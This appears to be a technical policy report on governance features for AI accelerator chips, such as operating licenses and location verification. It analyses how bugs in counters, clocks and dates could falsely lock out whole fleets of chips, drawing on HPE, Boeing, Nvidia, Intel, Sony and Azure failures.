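# False lockouts in AI chip governance features: how bugs disable whole fleets, and how to design and validate against them

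## What a governance feature can switch off, and what counts as a false lockout

A governance feature reports on or restricts a computer chip's use on behalf of someone other than the chip's operator. It can be part of the chip itself, its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware) or its enclosure. The chips here are AI accelerators, the processors that data centers install by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Interest in these features comes mostly from US export controls, which bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced accelerators without a government license, and from the smuggling that evades those controls. Some proposals would also let a government halt a dangerous training run.

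Some governance features could stop a chip from computing. A false lockout occurs when such a feature stops or restricts a chip whose use is authorized. Accelerators of one model share their circuits and often their firmware, so a single defect could stop a whole fleet at about the same time, much as a firmware defect disabled HPE solid-state drives once they had run for 32,768 hours. Nobody has publicly reported a false lockout on a deployed AI accelerator. The most detailed lockout designs exist only as papers, so the evidence has to come from those designs and from failures in other equipment.

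### From reporting to destruction

The mildest features only report information. Location verification is the main example, and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. Network congestion can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer, so the typical error is a failure to confirm that a chip is where it should be, which doesn't stop the chip from computing.

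An operating license has much more force, because a chip without a current one does not compute. It is a signed message that permits a particular chip to run for a stated amount of time or work. (An export license is a government's permission to ship the chip and has no effect on the hardware.) The authorizer is the body or bodies whose keys sign operating licenses. A chip's allowance is the time or work left under its current license.

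A chip could also enforce a ruleset, running some jobs and blocking others. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests as future work a license that would permit computation only for specific model weights or approved workloads. Nvidia shipped a cruder version in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Unlike a plain license, a ruleset requires the chip to distinguish one kind of job from another, and a mistake in doing so could block a single type of job while everything else on the chip appeared to work normally.

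The harshest option is a tamper response that destroys the chip, or the keys it needs, when sensors report physical interference. Unlocking the chip can't undo the damage if the alarm was false. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, rates tamper protection as of medium importance and lists automatic destruction as one possible form of it.

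### A firmware license, step by step

Petrie's 2024 paper is the simplest complete design for an operating license. He wanted something that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips already sold, within about a year. It works like this:

1. The authorizer writes a small license file and signs it with a private key. The file holds a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a license ID. The owner stores it in memory on the chip that keeps its contents without power.
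2. When the chip starts, it first verifies that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. The firmware then looks for a license and runs four checks. The device ID must match the chip, the license ID must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be a reasonable number (not negative, for example), and the signature must match the authorizer's public key, which sits inside the firmware.
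3. If the license passes, the firmware records its ID in secure memory, so that nobody can use the license twice, and adds the cycles to the allowance.
4. The chip runs normally while the firmware subtracts cycles from the allowance.
5. At zero the chip halts and the firmware looks for another license. If it finds none, the chip outputs an error message asking for more and does no computing until a valid license arrives.

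Petrie's example license is for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At one to two billion cycles a second, that is six to twelve days of running.

Every check that blocks a smuggler can also lock out a legitimate owner. If license IDs must rise, an owner who holds licenses 7 and 8 and loads 8 first can never use license 7, although the authorizer issued it in good faith. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in eFuses, on-chip fuses that can be blown once and never restored, but warns that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. That limits how many licenses the chip can accept in its lifetime, so he would make each license larger. He also proposes that the chip compare several usage meters to catch tampering and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagree. A faulty meter would then cancel the allowance even if nobody had tampered with the chip.

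Turning off the power also erases whatever remains of the current license. In the basic version this is little more than a nuisance, because the owner can keep several licenses on the chip and the next start uses another one. Petrie describes a fallback for chips without secure memory, in which the chip generates a new request at every start and waits for a signed answer, so every restart depends on reaching the authorizer.

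He estimated that development would take roughly three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, but noted that the estimate was hard to make without chip details that manufacturers do not publish. He also asked for outside auditors, red-teaming and a bug bounty. Nearly all of that scrutiny is directed at people who might break the lock. Such a program could report a clean result without ever testing whether a chip might reject an honest owner's valid license. Firmware does have the large advantage that the manufacturer can fix a bug with another update, provided that a locked chip still accepts one.

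### Thousands of blocks, each starting from zero

The 2025 design gives up that advantage to better resist physical attack. Firmware licensing makes the decision in a few places, so a skilled attacker with the right equipment needs to defeat only those. Petrie would instead spread thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, only while its own allowance is above zero. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

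Each block's allowance is zero when the power comes on. The block generates a nonce, a random number meant for one use, and the chip passes it to the authorizer, probably through the owner. The authorizer signs a license valid only for that nonce. The block verifies the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit and raises its allowance. The allowance then falls by one with each operation the block permits.

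After a power cut, a chip with the 2024 firmware restarts from a license in its own memory. A chip with the main 2025 design restarts with every block at zero and with new nonces that no earlier license can match, so nothing runs until the authorizer responds. For network failures, Petrie proposes issuing licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But in this design long licenses help only if the chip stays on, and a storm or grid failure can easily take out the power and the network together.

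The volume of traffic also changes. To estimate how likely two nonces are to collide, Petrie assumes a million chips, a thousand blocks on each chip and two licenses per block per day. At that scale, the authorizer would have to produce two billion signatures a day, and if it fell behind, it would lock out its own licensees.

Petrie points out that a fault in any local part of a chip makes the overall computation faulty. This makes attacks difficult, because an attacker must defeat blocks all over the chip without damaging the logic around them. It also means that one block that halts wrongly can stop the whole chip from working correctly. If, for illustration, each of a chip's 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of halting wrongly on a given day, independently of the rest, about 1% of chips would fail each day, or about 100 in a cluster of 10,000 chips. Petrie also recommends mixing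 several block types with different cryptography so that no single weakness unlocks the chip, but a defect in any one type could be enough to stop it.

He concedes that flaws in the blocks "could block legitimate chip usage", but expects the techniques that chipmakers already use on other ready-made circuit modules to mitigate the risk. That is reasonable up to a point, since chipmakers do get very complicated modules to work. But if an ordinary module halts the chip during testing, the testers know they have found a bug, whereas a security block is supposed to halt the chip under some conditions, so they need to know whether each halt was correct. And if a defect reaches the finished silicon, no update can rewrite the circuit.

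### Why these designs stop by default

In Petrie's design, a chip stops working unless its authorization is renewed. Petrie rejects the seemingly gentler option of letting chips run until they receive a message to stop, because no one can reliably deliver that message to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and with no internet connection. An owner who expects the message can also unplug the network cable. But the owner cannot forge a renewal, so the authorizer can rely only on its power to withhold one. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, after the handle on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

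The drawback is that a chip ends up in the same state whether its license was withheld or lost. Either way, its allowance reaches zero and it has no license that passes its checks. The authorizer may have refused to renew the license because the chip turned up in the wrong country. But the authorizer's server may also have crashed, the owner's script may have sent the file to the wrong rack, or the firmware may have misread a valid signature.

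A designer could try to separate the cases by having the authorizer send a signed refusal and having the chip treat silence more leniently. This might work against a careless owner, but a smuggler would block the refusal and get the lenient treatment. Any grace period (the time a chip may keep running after its license has expired or a check has failed) is therefore as long for the smuggler as for a hospital or university with a dead network link. The same applies to a reduced mode, in which the chip keeps a limited set of permitted functions.

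The argument depends on where the chips are. Petrie calls direct physical control of data centers the most straightforward way to govern AI hardware, and turns to off-switches because so many chips end up in places with little oversight. Where inspectors can enter a data center and count the accelerators, an owner who blocks a message risks being discovered, so the case for shutting chips down when messages stop arriving is much weaker. A design that treats every site as hostile exposes well-supervised sites to false lockouts because of the poorly supervised ones.

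### False lockouts, missed lockouts and the size of the damage

Use of a chip should count as authorized if the authorizer has approved it, even if the approval never reached the chip. A license lost in transit therefore causes a false lockout. If "authorized" meant "holding a license that the chip accepts", false lockouts would be impossible by definition, since any chip that stopped would lack such a license. A lockout is not false if an official wrongly refused to grant the license. The refusal may be a serious injustice, but the feature has carried out the official's decision, and chip testing would not catch the error.

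The opposite failure is a missed lockout, in which a governance feature lets a chip run when its use is not authorized. Petrie's objectives for the 2024 design cover both failures. The design should be unobtrusive to approved owners and make use as hard as possible for everyone else. Many design choices reduce one failure but increase the other. For example, a more sensitive glitch detector catches more attacks on the power supply. In the 2025 design, such a detector would reset a block's allowance, so it would also stop more chips in authorized use that merely had a bad power supply.

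The harm from false lockouts depends on three properties, so a count of lockouts is a poor measure of it. The first is whether the lockout is reversible. A chip that needs a fresh license is out of use for hours or days, while a destroyed chip is lost permanently. The second is how many chips are disabled together. Data centers handle single failures by keeping spares, but spares don't help in a common-cause failure, where one defect or event disables many devices at once, including the spares. The third is whether the operator gets a warning. An operator who can see an allowance running out has time to save the state of a training run and call the authorizer before the chips halt mid-calculation.

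The two designs, with a tamper response added, could produce quite different combinations:

| Cause | Reversible? | Chips affected | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's software fails to load the next license | Yes, by loading it | Usually one site | Yes, if the owner can read the remaining allowance |
| Power fails while the authorizer is out of reach (2025 design) | Yes, once contact returns | Every chip that lost power | None |
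| Firmware rejects a valid license (2024 design) | Yes, if a locked chip still accepts new firmware | Every chip with that firmware that meets the same condition | None, unless testing finds it first |
| The authorizer loses every copy of its signing keys (2025 design) | No, because the matching public key is part of the circuit | Every chip that depends on those keys | Until current allowances run out |
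| A tamper sensor misfires and destroys the chip | No | One, or all that felt the same disturbance | None |

Petrie treats the loss of all signing keys as an attack, though an accidental loss would do the same damage. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit what a thief could do with a stolen key. This would limit how many chips a lost key could affect, too.

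### Where things stand in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, the measure closest to becoming US law, concerns location rather than operating licenses. Sponsors introduced it in Congress in May 2025. By November 2026 it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the Act in the final package, and that the Act had changed very little. Congressional leaders had not yet released the package, and Congress had not yet passed it.

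The wording has loosened over time. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in August 2025 would have required each exported chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification". *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House defense bill on 28 June 2026, is broader. It would have the Secretary of Commerce require a mechanism for reliably verifying whether a chip sent abroad has gone illegally to a destination of concern. Ping-based location checks would qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits or attestations from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, so an exporter might comply without adding any function to the chip.

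Under the June text, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip outside a permitted area.) The Act would therefore not oblige Commerce to require a lockout, but it would not forbid one either. Two years after enactment, and annually for three years after that, Commerce would have to assess possible enhancements, including methods to prevent unauthorized use. The assessment would have to cover at least the effect on performance and the risk of new vulnerabilities. Commerce could then require the enhancements it found appropriate, though whether that power would extend to an operating license is a question for lawyers.

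Under Huizenga's text, the final rule may also require a report to the Commerce Department when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of the wrong hands, after allowing reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. A malfunction would then lead to a report while the chip kept running. Lawmakers circulated revised language in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so a designer should check the enacted wording.

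Nvidia has meanwhile acted before the law requires it to. On 30 November it announced that, for Commerce Department audits, some overseas cloud providers specializing in AI must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where those chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center processors. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described enrollment as a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia and voluntary elsewhere.

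Nvidia says its software can report a chip's location but cannot disable the chip. When it confirmed the software in December 2025, it described the data flow as read-only, with no way for its servers to write anything back to the chip. Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips* quoted the company as saying, "There is no kill switch." This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, though Nvidia also planned to publish the code, which would let outsiders check part of it. A wrong location could still hurt an honest provider if Nvidia or the government acted on it, for instance by holding back the next shipment. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties.

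Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Each processor would have to verify its license before connecting.

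## Counters that overflow or run out

A chip that runs on operating licenses must count its remaining allowance and the licenses it has used. Every counter has a maximum value, and some are stored in memory that accepts only a limited number of writes. Engineers have got such limits wrong in disk drives, an airliner and AI accelerators. The equipment worked normally for months or years, then stopped, or would have stopped, when a counter reached its limit. None of these counters belonged to a governance feature, but a license meter could fail the same way.

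### Drives that failed at 32,768 hours

In November 2019 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) warned customers that some of its solid-state drives would fail permanently after 32,768 hours of operation, or about 3.7 years, and that the data on them would be unrecoverable. The drives were in HPE's ProLiant, Synergy and Apollo servers and several of its storage products, according to the bulletin's text in StorageNewsletter's *HPE Firmware to Fix SSD Failure* (2019). HPE had learned of the defect from the drives' manufacturer. To prevent the failure, customers had to install new firmware, version HPD8, before a drive reached the limit. Updates for some versions were still missing a month later, according to *HPE SAS SSD Vulnerability* (2019), an advisory from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre.

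The number 32,768 suggests that a signed 16-bit counter overflowed. A 16-bit counter can hold 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, different patterns. In a signed counter, half of those patterns stand for negative values, so the counter runs from −32,768 to 32,767. In binary, 32,767 is a 0 followed by fifteen 1s, and adding one gives a 1 followed by fifteen 0s. A leading 1 marks a signed number as negative, so the processor reads the result as −32,768. A drive that added one to such a counter every hour would have a negative age at 32,768 hours.

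This explanation is an inference from the number. In its bulletin and later remediation guide, HPE blamed a firmware defect at the supplier and did not mention an overflow. The match is too exact to be chance, but it doesn't explain why a negative age would destroy a drive. Perhaps the firmware used the hour count to find its place in a log, and a negative number pointed somewhere outside it. A drive's count of power-on hours has to survive a power cut, so restarting the drive would not bring the count back below the limit.

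Many of the owners would have had RAID, which spreads data over several drives and can store enough extra information to rebuild the contents of a failed one. RAID-5, a common version, survives the loss of one drive but not two. If drives fail independently, a server has eight of them, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a rebuild takes a day, the chance that one of the other seven fails during the rebuild is about 1 in 5,000. But drives installed together have the same number of hours on them, and HPE warned that they "will likely fail nearly simultaneously". A spare drive that had been running in the same enclosure since the first day would have the same count, as would the drives in a backup server from the same delivery.

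### A limit that was not a power of two

Four months later HPE announced another defect, which made certain drives fail after 40,000 hours, or 4 years, 206 days and 16 hours. The consequences were the same, including permanent data loss. In its bulletin, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *Some SAS SSDs From HPE and Other Companies* (2020), HPE described the two defects as unrelated and said that other manufacturers might have sold the same drives. The journalist Carly Page reported in *HPE warns of 'critical' bug that destroys SSDs after 40,000 hours* that Dell EMC had issued an urgent update a month earlier that also mentioned failures at 40,000 hours.

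An ordinary overflow doesn't explain this number, because the nearest powers of two are 32,768 and 65,536. HPE gave no cause. A programmer could have typed in a round number as a limit or made a table too small, but that is a guess. Testers often set a counter just below each power of two and watch what happens when it crosses. That test would probably have caught the 32,768-hour defect but would have missed this one.

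A simulated run through five years of service, or 43,800 hours, would have reached both limits. But the product names of the four drive models with the 40,000-hour defect mention a three-year warranty, which is only 26,280 hours. A test that stopped at the end of the warranty would have found nothing wrong. Test firmware can advance the hour count much faster than real time, so the test does not have to take five years. But the count still has to pass through the ordinary values in between, unless someone proves that the logic is right for all of them.

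The second warning came before any affected HPE drive had failed, Page reported, and HPE expected the first failures in October 2020 at the earliest, seven months later. But HPE took more than one attempt to identify which systems were at risk. In the March bulletin it listed its SimpliVity systems as unaffected, but in its remediation guide it makes an exception to the October date for one of them, the OmniCube, which "could be at risk now".

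### Counters that restart with the power

Boeing found a similar fault in its 787 during laboratory testing. Each of the aircraft's four main generators has a control unit with a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power. The overflow puts the unit into a failsafe mode. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained in the Federal Register (2015) that if all four units had started at the same time, they would enter that mode together. The aircraft would then lose all alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight, and the crew could lose control.

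The FAA gave neither the counter's size nor its unit of time, but a signed 32-bit counter that ticks 100 times a second would fit, because it overflows after 2<sup>31</sup> hundredths of a second, or 248.6 days. As with the drives, the backup units did not help because they had all started counting at the same time. Entering a failsafe mode may be sensible when one control unit malfunctions and three others remain, but it is dangerous when the same fault occurs in all four.

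Turning off the power restarts this counter, so as an interim remedy the FAA ordered airlines to shut down each 787's electrical power at least every 120 days. An airline that missed one shutdown would still have reached only 240 days, just inside the limit. The permanent repair took much longer. Boeing issued its first instructions for installing corrected software in December 2015, but the FAA did not require the software in all six of each aircraft's generator control units until *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), which set a deadline in November 2019. The order covered only 55 aircraft registered in the United States, at about five hours of labor each.

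In the closest case in AI hardware, systems with Nvidia's B200 accelerator could hang after running for more than about 60 days without a restart. In its notes on the fix for the newer B300, Nvidia traced the hang to the firmware that manages NVLink, the high-speed connection between accelerators. This firmware has a counter that adds up the time it spends processing NVLink messages. According to Nvidia's *Improvements*, a list of firmware fixes, the crash happens at about 67 days and is caused by the handling of an overflow.

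Google Cloud's *Known issues* advises customers who rent B200 machines to suspect one of two firmware faults if work is interrupted after 65 days of uptime, and to reset the accelerators at least every 60 days. That five-day margin is much smaller than the FAA's, but a hung training job is also much less serious than an airliner losing power. Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* includes a permanent fix for Nvidia's own B200 systems, and the accelerator part of the update takes about ten and a half minutes.

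In this case, the number of days is a poor guide to the size of the counter. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds wraps after 49.7 days. To last 66 days, it would have to tick about 750 times a second, which is an odd rate to choose. Nvidia's description suggests that the counter adds up processing time, which could explain the poor fit because that total grows faster on a busy chip than on an idle one. An allowance that falls with each operation, as in Petrie's security blocks, would likewise run out sooner on a busy chip. Two chips with identical firmware could therefore reach the same faulty value on different days, and a few test chips with light workloads might not reach it until well after customers' chips had. Chips that share one large training job do similar work and would probably still fail close together.

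### Overflow in a license meter

The example license in Petrie's firmware design is for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, but he does not say how large the chip's meter should be. If the chip runs at 1.7 GHz (an assumed speed), the license lasts 6.8 days. The meter needs at least 50 bits to hold the number. The table gives the time that a counter of each width would take to wrap at that speed:

| Width | Unsigned counter | Signed counter |
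|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 2.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 48 bits | 1.9 days | 23 hours |
| 56 bits | 491 days | 245 days |
| 64 bits | 344 years | 172 years |

Anyone who turned on a chip with a 32-bit cycle counter would notice the overflow almost at once, unless the firmware handled the wrap. A 48-bit counter could run through an afternoon of tests without overflowing. A 56-bit counter is more dangerous than either, because it would probably pass every test run at normal speed and then fail while the customer's chips were still fairly new.

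Suppose a license file grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles but the meter has only 48 bits. The firmware checks the signature on the full number, accepts the license and copies the number into the meter, which keeps only the lowest 48 bits, leaving about 1.56 × 10<sup>14</sup> cycles, or 25 hours. An owner who renews once a week would find every chip stopped on the second day. If the firmware treats those 48 bits as a signed number, it is negative, which is worse. Petrie's firmware rejects negative allowances, so it would refuse a valid license, and the owner and the authorizer could both inspect the file without finding anything wrong.

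A meter that is wide enough for one license may overflow when a second is added. Petrie's security blocks add each new license to whatever remains of the old one. Suppose such a meter has 50 bits, and an owner renews a 10<sup>15</sup>-cycle license with half of it, or 3.4 days, remaining. The total should be 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, but a 50-bit meter wraps at about 1.13 × 10<sup>15</sup> and keeps only the excess, so the renewal cuts the remaining time to 2.5 days. Renewing in the last few hours would not cause an overflow.

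Errors near zero can cause a missed lockout instead. Firmware would probably subtract cycles in batches. If 500 cycles remain and the next batch is 1,000, an unsigned 64-bit meter wraps around to nearly its maximum, which gives the chip 344 years of unlicensed use. A signed meter would go to −500, which is harmless if the firmware halts the chip at zero or below, but lets the chip keep running if the firmware checks only for exactly zero.

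Extra meters can make matters worse, because Petrie's tamper check cancels the allowance when the meters disagree. If one meter has 48 bits and another has 64, they will agree for 1.9 days and then differ by 2<sup>48</sup> cycles. The firmware would mistake the difference for an attack, and all the chips that had started at the same time would lose their allowances together.

The cheapest protection is to use 64 bits everywhere, including in the license file and every intermediate calculation. Sixteen extra bits would probably add several hundred transistors to a security block that already has about 40,000. The designer can also make the meter stop at its maximum instead of wrapping, so that an owner who loads too many licenses loses some paid-for time but keeps a working chip. In testing, engineers can load starting values just short of each limit, so that a wrap due in 491 days happens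 within a few minutes. They should also test ordinary values because of defects like HPE's, which appeared at 40,000 hours.

### Memory that runs out

Some counters cannot return to zero. Petrie proposes leaving the random number generator out of some security blocks because it is hard to verify that one is working properly. Such a block would instead make each nonce from its fixed ID and a count of the licenses it has used. It would store the count in antifuses, tiny circuit elements that a high voltage switches permanently from 0 to 1, and each license would use up one antifuse.

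Petrie allots 2,000 antifuse bits to a block, enough for one license a day over five years (1,826 days) with 174 bits to spare. But elsewhere in the paper, he assumes two licenses a day when estimating the odds of a repeated nonce. At that rate, the bits would run out after 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. The paper is an early proposal, and either figure may be reasonable on its own, but a chip with 2,000 bits that used two licenses a day would stop working a little over halfway through its planned life.

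Restarts also use up bits, because a block that loses power loses its allowance and may need an extra license. With daily licenses, the 174 spare bits would cover one such restart about every ten days. A site with an unreliable power supply could have more restarts than that, and its chips would run out of bits before those at other sites. Google advises resetting a B200 every 60 days to avoid a bug in a different counter, which comes to about 30 resets in five years. If each reset also cleared the allowance, a chip with antifuse counters would use up to 30 bits on these resets.

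Petrie does not say what a block should do once it has used its last antifuse bit and can no longer produce a new nonce. If the block refuses further licenses, the lockout is permanent, because no firmware update can restore an antifuse. If it repeats its last nonce, the owner can reuse an old license forever. Blocks on the same chip would normally receive the same number of licenses and run out together. A data center that installed 10,000 chips at once and renewed them on one schedule could lose most of them within days, much as an HPE customer could lose a whole set of drives.

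A block may also have unused bits that it cannot write. Writing an antifuse takes a higher voltage than the rest of the logic uses, probably from a circuit that several blocks share. Petrie warns that an attacker might disable this supply, and an ordinary hardware fault could do the same. The designer then has to decide whether a block that cannot record a license should accept it anyway, which could allow the license to be reused, or refuse it, which could lock out a legitimate user.

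More bits would solve the basic shortage. Petrie gives 10,000 antifuse bits to another type of block, which uses no cryptography, so a larger allotment seems feasible. At one bit per license and two licenses a day, 10,000 bits would last 13.7 years. In that other block, however, the bits hold a secret that the authorizer also knows, and each license reveals up to 50 of them. Petrie budgets for about 100 licenses over five years, enough for one a month and about 40 restarts. After those 100 licenses, an attacker could have seen half the secret. Each further license would make forgery easier, so the authorizer would have to accept weaker security or refuse to renew an honest owner's license.

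Fuses are much scarcer in Petrie's firmware design, which has to rely on the few spare ones on existing chips. If each license takes one bit and lasts 6.8 days, 100 bits last 681 days, or about 1.9 years, and ten bits last only 68 days. Petrie suggests larger licenses, but each would have to last about 18 days for 100 bits to cover five years. That is 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which no longer fits in a 50-bit meter, so lengthening licenses to save fuses could cause an overflow unless someone rechecks the widths. Larger licenses also waste more whenever the power goes off, since this design loses the unused part.

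One clerical error could use up a chip's whole supply of license IDs. Because each new license must have a higher ID than the last, the chip has to remember the highest one it has used. Suppose it has 100 fuses and records the ID as the number blown, so ID 12 means twelve blown fuses. If the authorizer's software then issues license 100 instead of license 13, the license passes all four of Petrie's checks and the chip blows its remaining 88 fuses at once. The owner gets one more week of use, after which the chip can't accept another license. Limiting how far the ID may jump would prevent this, but the chip would then also reject a valid license if its owner had legitimately skipped several.

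Rewritable memory removes the one-time limit, but it can still wear out. Petrie notes that a chip could keep its allowance through a power cut if it had rewritable memory that outsiders could not alter. The firmware would then have to save the meter regularly. If each save erased the same block of flash memory, and the block could stand 100,000 erases, saving every minute would wear it out in 69 days, and saving every hour would wear it out in just over 11 years. The figure of 100,000 comes from Nvidia's *Bug Fixes in This Firmware Version*, which describes a bug in one of the company's network adapters. Repeated changes to the adapter's settings could cause so many erases that the adapter might stop working, and Nvidia changed the firmware to prevent this.

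It is easy to predict when a counter will run out if someone can read it. HPE's customers could look up the hours on each drive and work out how long they had to install the fix. A chip could similarly report its remaining fuse bits with every license request, and the authorizer could switch to longer licenses while enough bits remained for the change to help.

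## Clocks that stop, drift or give the wrong date

A counter that never overflows can still be wrong if its clock is faulty. The clock's oscillator, the circuit that produces the ticks, can stop. The clock can also run too fast or too slow, or lose the date when its power fails. Even when the clock is right, software can mishandle the date. Equipment from Intel, Sony and Microsoft has failed in these ways. None of it contained a governance feature, although two of Sony's consoles would not play games or videos that their owners had paid for.

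### A clock signal that wore out

By February 2017 Cisco was warning customers that some of its routers, switches and firewalls could fail early because a component that supplied a clock signal was wearing out. According to Cisco's *Clock Signal Component Issue*, failures could begin after about 18 months of operation, but the company expected no noticeable increase in failures until the third year. A failed unit would stop working, would not boot and could not be recovered.

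Cisco would not name the supplier, but a separate Cisco notice, revised as late as May 2025, lists a module with a "Rangeley" processor among the affected products. Rangeley is an Intel codename for the Atom C2000, a family of small server processors launched in 2013. Smith (2017), in *Semi-Critical Intel Atom C2000 SoC Flaw Discovered, Hardware Fix Required*, quotes Intel's description of the defect. The clock signal that the C2000 sends to the Low Pin Count bus, a slow connection for simple parts, may stop. Most manufacturers had put the memory that holds the start-up code on this bus. Without the signal, the processor could not read the code, so the machine was useless even if everything else in it worked.

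Intel blamed "a degradation of a circuit element under high use conditions". Smith suspected too much voltage on a transistor, as in an earlier Intel fault, but Intel did not confirm this.

It is unclear how many machines failed. Cisco set aside $125 million for expected failures, and Juniper and HPE also had affected products, according to CRN's *Cisco CFO Doesn't Anticipate Any Massive Revenue Impact From Faulty Clock Components*. But Synology, which used the same processors in storage devices, said it had seen no increase in failures, according to iTnews' *Dying Intel Atom processors take out network equipment*.

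Heat and heavy use speed up this kind of wear, so the machines would not all fail in the same hour, whereas HPE's drives could. Spares also do not wear while they are switched off in storage. But the operator, unlike HPE's customers, cannot tell when a unit will fail. Cisco said that no command would show the clock signal degrading and that running time was the only guide.

Intel produced a corrected version of the chip. Meanwhile, equipment makers modified their circuit boards, which could prevent the failure but not revive a dead board. Cisco replaced eligible units, starting with those that had run longest. Some customers then had to ask Cisco to transfer their software licenses, which were valid only for the old serial numbers. The owner of a replacement accelerator would have the same problem with operating licenses, since each one is valid only for a particular chip.

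A governance feature with its own clock adds a part that can wear out. If the clock stops, the feature could lock an accelerator whose computing circuits still work, and a firmware update might not fix it.

### A lost date and a slow drift

Sony's PlayStation 4 has a battery that keeps its clock running when the console is off. In 2021 a user called Forest removed the battery from a PS4 Slim and found that no game, on disc or downloaded, would start until the console had contacted Sony's servers. Video Games Chronicle's *User ‘proves’ once PS4’s internal CMOS battery dies* pointed out that if Sony ever closed its network, more than 115 million consoles could eventually become unable to play games. No such mass failure ever occurred.

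Owners can replace the battery, but according to ConsoleMods Wiki's *PS4:CBOMB Information*, the console also had to connect to Sony's network to reset its clock. A site with spare batteries but no network connection could not have recovered its consoles.

The date check seems to have had a trivial purpose. According to the modder Lance McDonald, Sony meant it to stop players from changing the clock to make their trophies, the dated awards they earn in games, look older than they were. The check also stopped honest owners from playing.

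Sony's fix fits McDonald's explanation. Firmware version 9.00, released in September 2021, let games start even when the console's battery was dead, and left the dates on new trophies blank. The official release notes did not mention the change, according to Video Games Chronicle's *PS4’s latest system update reportedly stops it losing functionality*. GameSpot's *PS4 Firmware Update Keeps Consoles From Being Potentially Bricked* reported that the YouTuber Modern Vintage Gamer had confirmed the change by removing the battery from an updated console.

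An accelerator with dated licenses could not use the same fix. If it accepted a blank date, a smuggler could remove the battery and run the chip forever. To restore the date safely, the chip could instead send a random number to the authorizer, which would return a signed message containing that number and the current time. The number would prevent the owner from reusing an old message to turn the clock back. But an honest owner whose battery had died would still need to reach the authorizer, as PS4 owners needed to reach Sony.

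A clock that runs slightly fast does much less harm. With an error of 100 parts per million, it gains 100 seconds in every million and would end a 90-day license about 13 minutes early. Many clocks are more accurate than that. Intel (2016) lists a tolerance of 35 parts per million in its C2000 datasheet, presumably for a reference clock, which would end the license about four and a half minutes early. A clock would have to run 1.1% fast, more than a hundred times the 100 parts per million error, to end the license a whole day early.

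Drift can still matter when software requires a chip's clock to closely match another clock. If a chip rejects any license whose issue time differs from its own time by more than five minutes, a clock that drifts by 100 parts per million would reach that limit in 35 days. The chip would then reject valid licenses until someone corrected its clock.

### Leap days

On 29 February 2012 parts of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, failed even though its clocks were right. Azure rents out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on shared physical servers. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) explains how one bad date led to servers going out of service across whole clusters:

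1. When a new virtual machine started, a program inside it created a certificate that would let it receive secret data in encrypted form. The certificate was supposed to last one year.
2. The program calculated the end date by adding one to the year. The result was 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the program failed to create the certificate and shut down.
3. A management program on the server waited 25 minutes for a response and then restarted the virtual machine. After three failures in a row, it reported that the server's hardware was faulty.
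4. The controller for that cluster, a group of about 1,000 servers, took the server out of service and moved its virtual machines to healthy ones. Each virtual machine needed a new certificate when it started again, so the same failure occurred there and the controller removed more good servers.
5. When the number of removed servers reached a preset threshold, the controller stopped all automatic repairs and updates in the cluster.

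The bug took effect at 4 p.m. Pacific time on 28 February, midnight in Universal Time. In clusters where Microsoft was already installing an update, many virtual machines were starting afresh, and the controllers reached the threshold after 75 minutes, the length of three timeouts. Engineers found the bug at 6:38 p.m. and 17 minutes later stopped customers everywhere from starting or changing services, which Microsoft had never done before. Most applications running on several virtual machines stayed up. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Azure Suffering Major Outage* (2012) reports that, according to Microsoft at the time, the outage affected fewer than 3.8% of hosted services.

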